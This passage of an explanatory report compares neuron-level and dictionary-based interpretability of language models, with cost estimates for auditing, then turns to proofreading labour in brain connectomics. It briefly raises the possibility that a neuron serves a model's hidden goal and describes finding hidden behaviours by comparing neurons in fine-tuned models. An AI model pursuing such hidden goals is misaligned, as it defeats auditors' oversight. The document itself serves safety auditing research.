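An average can also hide concentrated damage. If the whole 2.9% increase fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would nearly quadruple (assuming they started at the average). Weak activations might therefore matter a lot in unusual situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes the related point about the choice of prompts that ordinary text may contain little of the unexpected behaviour interpretability research set out to explain and anticipate.

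Tigges and colleagues next asked how many functions each neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, then grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. But some neurons have rare modes, including a Colorado neuron with one for tornadoes. This would worry a safety auditor, because a neuron with a harmless label could have a rare mode that serves a hidden goal.

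AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using a description, a judge model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is easy to reject, since most of it has nothing to do with the description. The judge would also do worse at finding rare events. If it is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, and the neuron fires on one passage in a hundred, about five in six of the passages it flags would be false alarms.

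A harder test is to simulate a neuron's activity from its description. Switching off a neuron damages the model's predictions, and the researchers measured how much of that damage they could undo by putting back the simulated activity. It undid 73% of what the best possible simulation could. If switching off a neuron did 10 units of damage and the best possible simulation could undo 8, the simulation based on the description would undo about 5.8. This result covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activity and below the 3rd, so it makes sense to describe those activations first, but the weaker ones remain largely undescribed.

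A model also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Vague descriptions would probably not have allowed this, so it is good evidence that the descriptions identify what activates a neuron most strongly, though the neuron may also respond to other things.

### What happens in larger models

These measurements all come from one model. The inneratom-ai group repeated the first test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

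| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as parameters grew a hundredfold. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed on each token still rose about twentyfold.

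For comparison, the dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token. The comparison favors the dictionary because its standard of accuracy is looser, but the gap is more than a thousandfold. At one minute per neuron, reading all the neurons that the largest Gemma model needs for a single token would take 2.4 person-years, although the labels could be reused on other tokens.

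The same group found that mixture-of-experts designs can make neurons look more selective than they are. A router decides which tokens each expert receives, so an expert's neurons may respond to few kinds of token only because they receive few kinds. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead of the router. The group had not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

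### Circuits made of neurons

An auditor usually wants to explain one decision, which takes far fewer neurons than reproducing everything the model predicts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They ranked neurons by their influence, kept the top ones and fixed the rest at their average activity. They scored the result as

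$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms, $C$ is the circuit alone, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate unit averaged out. About 200 neurons gave a score close to 1. When the researchers averaged out only those neurons, the model lost nearly all of its preference for the right verb. Circuits made from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same quality.

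Neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons because of two technical choices. Those comparisons measured the MLP's output, where different neurons' contributions are already mixed together, and the circuits found there were about 100 times as large. They also estimated influence with a noisier method. Arora and colleagues' version of that method took ten backward passes through the model, while the alternative they prefer takes one.

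They then traced the Dallas question in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Automatic tracing found 257 influential neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku with a dictionary. For five of the six groups, changing the group's activity altered the model's answer in the direction the label implied. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could flip the answer from the capital to the state.

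Such circuits are still large. For the verb task, keeping more than 80% of the behaviour took about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 most influential neurons. Arora and colleagues consider a reasonably complete circuit too large for a person to interpret easily, which is partly why they built the *ADAG* pipeline. They also hold attention weights fixed, so their circuits, like most graphs made with dictionaries, don't show how those weights are computed.

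Some of the apparent muddle in neurons comes from looking only at what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what neurons add to the output. One Llama neuron adds "John" when the model has to name either the writer of the fourth Gospel or the password cracker John the Ripper. The neuron's automated description, based on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, as superposition would suggest, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

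### What dictionaries still offer

Anthropic's 2025 comparison favoured dictionaries over neurons. Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with a baseline that kept only the neurons above an activation threshold, and the CLTs did better on every metric. But they also noticed, as Goodfire later did, that stronger neuron activations are easier to interpret, and they said neurons could still produce useful insights in their tracing method.

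Arora and colleagues object that this baseline chose neurons by how active they were. A neuron can be very active without affecting the answer. Ameisen and colleagues did not report results from running their own tracing algorithm on neurons instead of CLT features, so the benefit of the dictionary remains unclear. Arora and colleagues compared neurons mainly with sparse autoencoders, which are simpler than CLTs.

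The two units also overlap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* identifies many transcoder features that are in effect copies of single neurons, with matching inputs, outputs and activity. The remaining features change when the dictionary is retrained from a different random start, but many represent interpretable concepts that don't correspond to any one neuron. An auditor needs the dictionary to find those concepts, but can't be sure that they belong to the model rather than to a particular training run. A compromise may be possible, because dictionaries can be trained to build these features from small sets of neurons with little loss of accuracy.

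*Media Monitor* summarises established researchers' criticism of the October essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

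Hilton's figure doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90%. Knowing what each neuron mainly does explains little about how millions of neurons produce an answer together, and Cammarata agrees that the importance of combinations is an open question. All three critics were responding to the essay, about three weeks before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements. Goodfire has a commercial stake in the debate. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

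The newer evidence weakens superposition as an explanation for why neurons seem to lack one clear job, but their outputs still overlap in the residual stream. In Kimi K3, about 55,000 neurons run in a typical layer on each token, and they all write to a stream only 7,168 numbers wide, so their directions have to overlap. Even if every neuron had one clear job, the connections between them would still interfere.

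### Models built to be readable

A developer could instead build a model with simpler circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections, and the model couldn't spread a computation over many of them.

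The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and pruned the model to the smallest part that could still do each one. The quotation-mark circuit uses two neurons, five channels of the residual stream, and one query-key channel and one value channel in an attention layer. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and the other tells single from double. Attention then copies the type of quotation mark to the end of the string. The circuit works with the rest of the model removed, and the model fails at the task without the circuit. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

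Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser makes a model less capable. Larger models ease this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

If the ratio held for a model as capable as Kimi K2, training would take $3\times10^{26}$ to $3\times10^{27}$ FLOPs, roughly 70 to 700 times as much as a CLT with 100 million features. At $2 per H100-hour and half of peak speed, training would cost about $340 million to $3.4 billion, and every later use of the model would be more expensive too.

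Gao and colleagues also have preliminary results from training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with connections that translate between the two at each layer. An auditor could then study a model that people use. But this again requires training a second model and checking how faithfully it matches the first. Arora and colleagues suggest that ordinary designs may already be moving towards sparsity, citing mixture-of-experts models.

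### What each route would save

Using neurons would save the 2.3 million H100-hours estimated for a K2 dictionary, along with the memory to hold it. It would also remove the error nodes that block some attribution graphs, because neurons are part of the model itself and leave no reconstruction error.

Some work might also carry over between versions of a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. A model trained from scratch would need new neuron labels. In the same study, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

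However, the number of descriptions would grow. Kimi K3 has about 254 million neurons with two poles each, or about 508 million poles, which is about five times the number of features in a 100-million-feature dictionary. The table gives two prices per description. A tenth of a cent is about what Patel and colleagues paid per feature when they used GPT-5 mini to label their attribution graphs, and one dollar is an assumed price for an agent that runs experiments before writing the description.

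| What the auditor describes | Descriptions | At $0.001 each | At $1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every neuron pole in Kimi K3 | 508 million | $508,000 | $508 million |
| Every feature in a large dictionary | 100 million | $100,000 | $100 million |
| Neurons in 10,000 circuits of 257 neurons | up to 2.6 million | $2,600 | $2.6 million |

A sampling audit would therefore do better to describe neurons only as they appear in circuits. In an exhaustive audit, the neurons that are hard to describe would take up much of the human labour. If 2% to 4% of K3's poles were still not understood, the share Cammarata estimates for Qwen3-32B, spending one minute on each would take 85 to 170 person-years. A minute is probably too short, since these are the hard cases.

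Weight-sparse models would save more reading per circuit than either alternative, because a person can read a nine-part circuit at a glance. But they shift work to the developer, who has to train and run a far less efficient model. The auditor still has to decide which behaviours to look for and write a task that isolates each one, as OpenAI's researchers did by hand for the 20 behaviours they studied.

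## Why did proofreading become the bottleneck in mapping brains?

AI models can draft descriptions of another model's features or neurons very cheaply, which leaves people with much of the checking. Connectomics has divided the work similarly since the late 2010s, and several projects recorded how long their proofreaders took. Neurons in connectomics are cells with physical outlines, so a tracing is either right or wrong. Even so, proofreading costs more than any other stage, according to *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* (Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026).

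### From brain tissue to a wiring diagram

The hemibrain, a map of roughly half of a fruit fly's central brain, shows how the stages fit together. In *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, Scheffer, Xu and colleagues (2020) describe removing the brain of a five-day-old fly, staining it with heavy metals to make cell membranes visible in an electron microscope, and embedding it in epoxy resin. They cut the resin block into 20-micrometre-thick slabs with a heated diamond knife, losing only about 30 nanometres of tissue between adjacent slabs.

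An electron microscope photographed the surface of a slab, an ion beam shaved off a very thin layer, and the microscope photographed the newly exposed surface. Two machines imaged 13 slabs this way, producing 26 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each 8 nanometres wide. The finest branches of a fly's neurons can be as thin as 15 nanometres, or about two voxels across.

Cutting and mounting warp the tissue, so software flattened the images of each slab and lined up the slabs to make branches continue across the joins. Segmentation then divided the volume into cells, and other neural networks detected the synapses. In a fly, one release site usually faces several receiving cells, so the networks found far more receiving sites (about 64 million) than release sites (about 9.5 million).

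Researchers turn the images into a wiring diagram by assigning both ends of each synapse to the cells that contain them. The hemibrain's diagram has about 25,000 neurons and 3 million connections, and takes up 26 megabytes, about a millionth the size of the images. But the diagram is only as accurate as the segmentation, because a mistake about where one cell ends changes which cells seem to be connected.

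### How software traces one cell at a time

Older segmentation programs worked in two steps. They first marked the places likely to be boundaries between cells, and then grouped the voxels that lay between boundaries. Januszewski, Maitin-Shepard and colleagues (2016), in *Flood-Filling Networks*, replaced both steps with a single neural network that traces one cell at a time:

1. Software picks a starting point that probably lies inside a cell.
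2. The network receives a small box of the image around that point, along with a map of the voxels it has already assigned to the cell.
3. It outputs a new estimate of how likely each voxel in the box is to belong to the cell.
4. Where the cell seems to continue through a side of the box, software moves the box that way and runs the network again.
5. When the cell stops growing, software saves it as a segment and picks a new starting point in the unclaimed space.

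Because each output becomes part of the next input, the network can revise an early guess as it sees more of the cell. But it has to run many times for each cell. FlyWire, a later map of a whole fly brain, used the older boundary method because it needed less computing.

A flood-filling network also needs examples that people have already traced. Scheffer and colleagues trained theirs on about 5 billion voxels from two slabs, roughly one voxel in 5,000. At first it did badly on the other slabs, whose images looked slightly different, so the team had to train another network to make those images resemble the training data.

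### Splits, merges and why merges are worse

Segmentation software makes two kinds of mistake. In a false split, it breaks one neuron into several pieces. In a false merge, it joins two neurons into one. (Proofreaders name an edit after what it does, so a "split edit" repairs a merge.)

A false split near the tip of a branch only loses the few synapses beyond the break, but a false merge adds connections that don't exist. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah et al., 2024), the main paper on FlyWire, reports that the median neuron wholly within the brain receives input from 11 others and sends output to 13. Suppose that software merges two such neurons with no partners in common. The merged object appears to have 22 inputs and 26 outputs, and all 48 connections are assigned to a cell that doesn't exist. Someone tracing signals through it would count 22 × 26 = 572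 routes from an input to an output. The two real neurons provide only 2 × 11 × 13 = 286, so half of the routes are false.

A false merge does more damage when one of the neurons is large. The best-connected neuron in the fly brain has 5,080 input partners and 6,399 output partners, and a small neuron merged with it would appear to have all of those partners.

Merges can also form chains, so three merges can join four neurons into one object. If merges joined random pairs of neurons, one object would start to absorb a large share of the brain once the number of merges exceeded about half the number of neurons. Real merges happen between neighbours, so the exact threshold would differ.

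Developers therefore usually run segmentation in two stages. As *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning* explains, the first stage deliberately cuts neurons into too many pieces so that almost no false merges occur, and the second joins the pieces that seem to belong together. Scheffer and colleagues measured what the second stage gained and lost in the hemibrain:

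| | Before joining | After joining |
|---|---|---|
| Expected length traced without an error | 163 micrometres | 585 micrometres |
| Share of wiring in segments with a false merge | 0.25% | 27.6% |

For comparison, a central-brain neuron in FlyWire has an average of 2,130 micrometres of wiring. Earlier projects prioritised avoiding merges over almost everything else because merges were so hard to repair. Scheffer and colleagues accepted many more of them because their new proofreading tools made repairs faster.

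A repair still took several steps. A proofreader judged whether the shape of each supposed neuron was odd enough to suggest a merge, which people still did much better than software. The proofreader then marked points that should belong to different cells, and the software redrew the boundary. Complicated cases went back for another check. Once few large merges remained, proofreaders joined the biggest loose pieces into recognisable neurons and then attached smaller fragments, starting with those that would change the wiring diagram most.

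The software that detects synapses also makes many mistakes, but researchers leave most of them uncorrected. Scheffer and colleagues calculated that checking every synapse in the hemibrain by hand, at 1,000 a day, would take more than 230 working years. FlyWire's researchers didn't proofread synapses either. In most analyses, they counted two neurons as connected only if the software had found at least five synapses between them.

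This works because synapse errors tend to average out. If a detector has an 80% chance of finding each synapse, and its misses are independent, a connection with ten synapses has a 99% chance of reaching the threshold of five. A false merge doesn't average out, because it moves all of a neuron's synapses at once.

### The labour record

Researchers spent a decade on the first connectome, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, without any of this software. According to *Whole-brain imaging reaches new heights (and lengths)*, they cut the worm into slices 50 nanometres thick, photographed them with an electron microscope, and lined up thousands of prints by hand. According to the review *Learning from connectomics on the fly*, researchers later produced most of a map of the fly larva's brain, which has about 3,000 neurons, by manual tracing. An adult fly has more than 40 times as many. In UKRI's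 *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, Sebastian Seung, one of FlyWire's leaders, says that nobody could have reconstructed the adult fly's whole wiring diagram manually.

The table gives the labour for each project. The time per neuron is calculated from the other columns, and the figure for the worm assumes one person working full-time for ten years.

| Project | Neurons | Labour (person-years) | Time per neuron | Source |
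|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, 1986 | 302 | 10 (assumed) | 66 hours | Jain and Lichtman |
| Hemibrain, 2020 | about 25,000 | more than 50 | 4 hours | Scheffer and colleagues |
| FlyWire, 2024 | 139,255 | 33 | 28 minutes | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Male fly nervous system, 2025 | 166,691 | 44 | 32 minutes | Berg and colleagues |
| MICrONS mouse volume, merged cells only | about 5,500 | 2.5 | 55 minutes | Martinez and colleagues |

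FlyWire's proofreaders, who included volunteers, made 3,013,513 edits. Dorkenwald and colleagues timed about 29,000 early tasks and calculated an average of 79 seconds per edit, which gives an estimated total of about 66,000 hours, or 33 person-years.

Proofreading time fell from four hours per neuron in the hemibrain to 28 minutes in FlyWire, partly because FlyWire includes the fly's optic lobes, whose many neurons average only 0.69 millimetres of wiring, compared with 2.13 for central-brain neurons. FlyWire contains about 149 metres of wiring, so proofreading took about 27 minutes per millimetre. At that rate, an average central-brain neuron would take just under an hour, so the improvement over the hemibrain for comparable neurons is probably closer to fourfold than eightfold.

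Proofreading time per neuron did not fall further in the next large project. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) mapped the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, using flood-filling networks and images that were sharper in depth than FlyWire's. Proofreading the map took an estimated 44 person-years, slightly more per neuron than in FlyWire. The two projects covered different tissue and may have set different standards, so the better images and segmentation may still have saved some work.

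MICrONS is a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. Proofreaders spent the 2.5 person-years in the table on about 5,500 cells that software had wrongly merged with others. They needed an average of 43 minutes, including training time, to find, confirm and make a single split edit. The total is 55 minutes per cell, or between one and two such edits. Tracing these cells' long axons (the branches that carry their output) to the end would take more work.

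None of the maps behind these totals is perfect. FlyWire's proofreaders focused on the thick main branches of each neuron and added thin twigs only when they came across them or a researcher wanted them.

### Extrapolating to a mouse

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. At FlyWire's rate of 28 minutes each, proofreading them would take some 16,600 person-years if they were as small as fly neurons. But Scheffer and colleagues note that the whole fly brain is about the size of the input branches of one pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the mammalian cortex.

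Longer neurons give software more chances to make a mistake. If errors occur at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per millimetre, the chance that a neuron with $L$ millimetres of wiring has none is

$$P(\text{no errors})=e^{-\lambda L}$$

If software makes an average of one error every 10 millimetres of wiring, it has a 90% chance of correctly tracing a neuron with 1 millimetre of wiring. The chance falls to 37% at 10 millimetres and below 1% at 50 millimetres. The same software could therefore get most fly neurons right and almost every long mouse neuron wrong.

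Wellcome, a British charity that funds research, estimated the labour at about 100,000 person-years with current technology. Its *Scaling up connectomics* (2023) describes manual proofreading as the step that would take the most time and money. The table compares Wellcome's estimate with some simple extrapolations.

| Basis | Person-years for a mouse brain |
|---|---|
| FlyWire's 28 minutes per neuron | 16,600 |
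| MICrONS's 55 minutes per merged cell | 32,000 |
| Wellcome's estimate | about 100,000 |
| The hemibrain's 4 hours per neuron | 140,000 |
| FlyWire's total, multiplied by relative brain size | 215,000 |

The last row uses a ratio of 6,500 between the sizes of the mouse and fly brains. Its estimate is probably too high, because fly tissue is more densely wired. Dorkenwald and colleagues report 7.4 synapses per cubic micrometre in the fly brain and fewer than one in mammalian cortex. The MICrONS row assumes that every neuron needs separating from another, which is too pessimistic, but it leaves out most of the work of following axons. Wellcome's estimate falls within the range and implies nearly three hours per neuron, six times as long as FlyWire's proofreading took.

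Wellcome recommends a timeline of 10 to 15 years for the whole project. Even if proofreading started on the first day, 100,000 person-years of work would require 6,700 to 10,000 people working full-time throughout. In practice, they would have to wait for images. Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer*, which summarises the Wellcome report, says imaging would take 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years.

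### What a mouse connectome would cost

Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adapts Wellcome's costs for each stage:

| Stage | Cost |
|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million |
| Alignment and segmentation | $800 million |
| Proofreading | $7 billion to $21 billion |

By these figures, proofreading accounts for 86% to 95% of the total, so Payne's claim that it accounts for more than 95% is true only at the top of the range. Payne works for E11 Bio, a non-profit developing a method to reduce proofreading, and so has a reason to stress the problem. Payne also mentions that storing the raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. Adding $1 billion would lower proofreading's share to between 77% and 91%, but it would still cost several times as much as everything else combined.

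*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from about $16,500 for *C. elegans* to about $100 in recent projects on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, a mouse brain's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, the bottom of Wellcome's range for proofreading alone. The cost per neuron is probably higher for a mouse, because its neurons are larger and researchers had not finished proofreading the zebrafish brains.

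### Where the work went

When researchers traced neurons by hand, they did most of the checking as they traced. Software then took over the tracing. In 2018, Google's *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude* still described automated interpretation of the images, rather than their collection, as the main bottleneck. A single cubic millimetre of brain can produce more than 1,000 terabytes of data. Flood-filling networks and similar methods made it possible to segment volumes of that size, and proofreading the output became the largest job.

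Labour per neuron still fell about 140-fold between *C. elegans* and FlyWire, assuming the worm took ten person-years. But FlyWire has 461 times as many neurons, so the total labour more than tripled. Automation had made it practical to attempt much larger brains, and even a little checking per neuron adds up to a lot of work over a whole brain.

Imaging can be a bottleneck too. Scheffer and colleagues wrote in 2020 that imaging time was the main obstacle to larger volumes with their type of microscope. Berg and colleagues overcame this by running seven microscopes for 13 months, which gave them six times as many voxels as the hemibrain. But buying more microscopes would cost a small fraction of what proofreading a mouse brain would.

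Better segmentation reduces the number of corrections, but it doesn't reduce the labour in proportion. Proofreaders have to inspect a neuron to find out whether it contains an error, and a neuron with one error can take nearly as long to inspect as one with several. Dorkenwald and colleagues found that tasks with fewer than five edits took much more time per edit than the rest, and they adjusted their estimate of FlyWire's total labour to allow for this.

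Other projects also spent more time on each edit. Martinez and colleagues studied a map of a zebrafish spinal cord on which proofreaders had spent about 5,300 hours making 50,000 edits, or more than six minutes per edit. Most of those edits joined pieces of the same cell, which is the easier kind of repair. In MICrONS, the average split edit took 43 minutes, about 33 times as long as the average edit in FlyWire. Some of the difference comes from the kind of edit and from training time, which the MICrONS figure includes, but the figure also includes the time spent finding and confirming the error.

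If a mouse project had only FlyWire's 33 person-years of labour, proofreaders could spend 3.4 seconds on each neuron. At 79 seconds per edit, they could make one correction for every 23 neurons, with no time to look at the other 22. They could finish in that time only if software made most of the corrections itself or reliably picked out the few neurons that needed a person's attention.

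## What did crowdsourcing and automated proofreading change?

In the early 2010s, when software could not yet correct many of its own mistakes, neuroscientists recruited thousands of volunteers through an online game to correct them. Trained teams now do most of this work, and human corrections have become training data for programs that take over part of the proofreading.

### Colouring in neurons

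Sebastian Seung's laboratory opened the game Eyewire to the public in 2012. The game divided a block of mouse retina into small cubes, and software had already split each cube into fragments. A player saw one cube with part of a neuron coloured in and clicked on the fragments that seemed to continue it. MacLean (2013), in *Changing the rules of the game*, describes the task as colouring in neurons. Several players worked on each cube, and the software kept the fragments that enough of them had chosen. Where the agreed branch left the cube, the game opened the next cube to other players.

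Voting lets people with little training produce fairly reliable answers. If five players judge a fragment, each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{5-k}\approx 0.94$$

Voting takes five times the labour, and it helps much less where the image itself is misleading, because most players then make the same mistake. The game therefore still needed experts. For *Special nuclear layer contacts between starburst amacrine cells in the mouse retina*, a study of one cell type, players reconstructed the neurons while four of the researchers supervised them.

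Eyewire's volunteers took about a year to proofread 400 ganglion cells, the neurons that carry the retina's output to the brain. *Eyewire II* (Ströh, Ebert and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took about 9,250 actions per cell, or 3.7 million in all. In the paper's new map of a much larger piece of mouse retina, the average ganglion cell needed 55 edits. The two projects used different procedures, so actions and edits aren't quite equivalent, but most of the 170-fold drop comes from better segmentation.

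### From crowds to trained teams

According to Dorkenwald and colleagues, experts in fly laboratories did much of the early proofreading for FlyWire, the map of a whole fly brain, and concentrated on the neurons they wanted to study. Central teams at Princeton and Cambridge, with help from volunteers, proofread most of the many neurons that remained. The paper's affiliations also include SixEleven, an outsourcing company in the Philippines. More than 200 people made over 100 edits each.

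FlyWire also chose its volunteers more selectively. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system*, a study of the fly's optic lobe, explains that the project invited the top 100 Eyewire players. The game had thus served partly as a way to find and train good proofreaders. After three months of proofreading, the organisers encouraged the players to label neurons by type when they felt confident, using a visual guide to the known types.

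Eyewire II had 28 researchers, 72 paid and trained specialists and 11 volunteers. In 12 months they proofread more than 25,000 of an estimated 100,000 cells. The time depended heavily on the type of cell:

| Cell type in the retina | Median edits | Median minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar cells | 0 | 2 |
| Narrow-field amacrine cells | 14 | 19 |
| Medium-field amacrine cells | 33 | 34 |
| Ganglion cells | 41 | 39 |
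| Wide-field amacrine cells | 35 | 41 |

The typical bipolar cell needed no correction, but a person still spent two minutes checking it. At that rate, checking all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take almost 1,200 person-years, even if the software had made no mistakes. Reducing that total requires leaving some neurons unchecked.

Crowds were good at making millions of simple judgements when software could do little more than cut images into fragments. Better segmentation made most of those judgements unnecessary. The remaining work tends to require looking at the whole cell and knowing something about what such a cell should look like, and training someone to do this is worthwhile only if they stay. Recent projects have relied on fairly small teams. For example, 155 proofreaders spent a total of about 38.6 person-years on the fly brain and nerve cord mapped in *Distributed control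 circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026).

Eyewire II kept some of the game's redundancy. Several paid proofreaders regularly checked the same cell, and they deferred to promoted experts on difficult spots. Outside researchers had to complete tutorials and pass an assessment before they could edit.

Ströh and colleagues also used disagreement to direct expert attention when sorting cells into types. Experts labelled some cells, and a classifier trained on those labels predicted a type for every cell. A labelled cell received an agreed type only if the expert's label was among the classifier's three most likely types and had a probability of at least 10%. Experts re-examined the mismatches. An unlabelled cell received the classifier's predicted type only if that type's probability was above 75%.

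### Software that learns from corrections

Finding an error can take longer than fixing it. In 2017 Haehn, Kaynig and colleagues trained neural networks to find likely errors and suggest corrections, so that a proofreader only had to accept or reject each one.

*Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a much larger project, the map of a male fly's nervous system. The researchers trained a network on 40,000 of the decisions proofreaders had already made about whether to join pairs of fragments. For each pair, the network receives a small cube of the image and the outlines of the two fragments, and it estimates whether they belong to the same neuron. Adding information about the fragments' wider shape and synaptic partners improved the results slightly.

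They tested the network on 20,000 other decisions. Only about a fifth of the proposed joins were correct, so proofreaders had spent most of their time rejecting bad ones. The network could find 90% of the correct joins while being right about 90% of those it selected. Out of 1,000 proposals, 200 would be correct. The network would pick out 200 and include 180 of the correct ones. Proofreaders who checked only those 200 would get 90% of the benefit for 20% of the work, and would still catch the network's false alarms. (The paper's conclusion gives the saving as 20%, but the calculation gives 80%.)

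Huang and colleagues then let the software make some joins automatically. They ran it on about a million loose fragments that nobody had examined, and it attached 200,000 of them to proofread neurons. Two proofreaders reviewed a sample of 2,000 proposed joins. They sometimes disagreed, and they could mark a case as impossible to decide from the images. The researchers chose a threshold at which they expected fewer than 3% of joins to be wrong, which could still mean up to 6,000 mistakes.

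Doing this by hand, at 200 fragments a day, would have taken about four person-years. But the project would otherwise have left these fragments alone, so the software added coverage without reducing anyone's workload. The share of synapses with an identified neuron on both sides rose by only 1.3 percentage points.

### How much work would a mouse brain still need?

Google's PATHFINDER improves the reconstruction before people proofread it. It divides the images into fragments, finds possible ways to assemble them, and scores how plausible each resulting shape is as a neuron. For example, an axon that turns back on itself just after a join suggests that the join is wrong. PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier method on all the axons in a block of mouse cortex. Its developers calculate that proofreaders could work up to 84 times as fast as earlier estimates for a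 whole mouse brain assumed.

The scoring step needs examples of real neurons, which people have to verify. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes a way to supplement them with synthetic examples. A model called MoGen learned from 1,795 verified mouse axons to turn a random cloud of points into the shape of a piece of neuron. Human experts couldn't tell the results from real pieces. When synthetic shapes made up 10% of PATHFINDER's training data, it made 4.4% fewer errors on mouse axons held back for testing, mostly because it made fewer false merges. Google estimates this would save 157 person-years of work on a mouse brain.

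That number also gives a rough idea of the work left. If labour falls in proportion to errors, proofreading would take about 3,600 person-years, of which 157 is 4.4%, instead of the 100,000 Wellcome estimated earlier. Over a project of 10 to 15 years, that would occupy 240 to 360 people instead of thousands. At the labour costs implied by Wellcome's estimates, the work would cost $250 million to $750 million. Alignment and segmentation would cost $800 million, so proofreading would no longer be the largest cost.

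There are reasons to be cautious about these estimates. The 84-fold reduction seems to rest on a more pessimistic baseline of about 300,000 person-years, since going from 100,000 to 3,600 is only a 28-fold reduction. The 3,600 person-years also amount to six minutes per neuron, only three times as long as Eyewire II's proofreaders took on cells that typically needed no edits. PATHFINDER's developers measured its errors on axons in one block of cortex, but a whole brain contains many kinds of tissue and more chances for damaged or missing slices.

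Researchers can also make mistakes easier to see by changing the tissue so that each neuron produces its own random mixture of marker proteins, which acts as a barcode under a light microscope. With ten proteins, each present in a random half of the cells, the chance that two given neurons share a barcode is about 1 in 1,000. Two fragments with matching barcodes therefore probably belong to the same neuron, and a segment whose barcode changes partway along probably contains a false merge. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to reduce manual proofreading substantially. E11 Bio (2024), which is developing such a method, expects the cost of mapping a whole brain to fall at least 100-fold, partly through cheaper imaging and segmentation.

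A barcode is useful because it provides evidence separate from the electron microscope images. Software trained on those images can fail where they are ambiguous, and so may a proofreader looking at them.

### General models and specialised ones

A general-purpose AI model might be able to proofread without special training. Brown, Kirjner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ConnectomeBench*, using edits from FlyWire and from the MICrONS map of mouse cortex. They showed the models pictures of neurons from three angles and asked whether two pieces belonged to the same cell, or whether one piece wrongly combined two cells.

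OpenAI's o4-mini did best. At first it judged 66% of the fly joins and 70% of the mouse joins correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers read its explanations, found several false assumptions and wrote seven rules to counter them. One rule was that a large gap between two pieces may mean only that some images are missing. With these rules the scores rose to 75% and 79%, compared with 84% and 90% for trained students. On false merges, o4-mini scored about 62% and the students 74% to 80%.

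The students' scores show that the pictures alone aren't always enough to determine the answer. Proofreaders can rotate a cell, follow it further and look at the original images.

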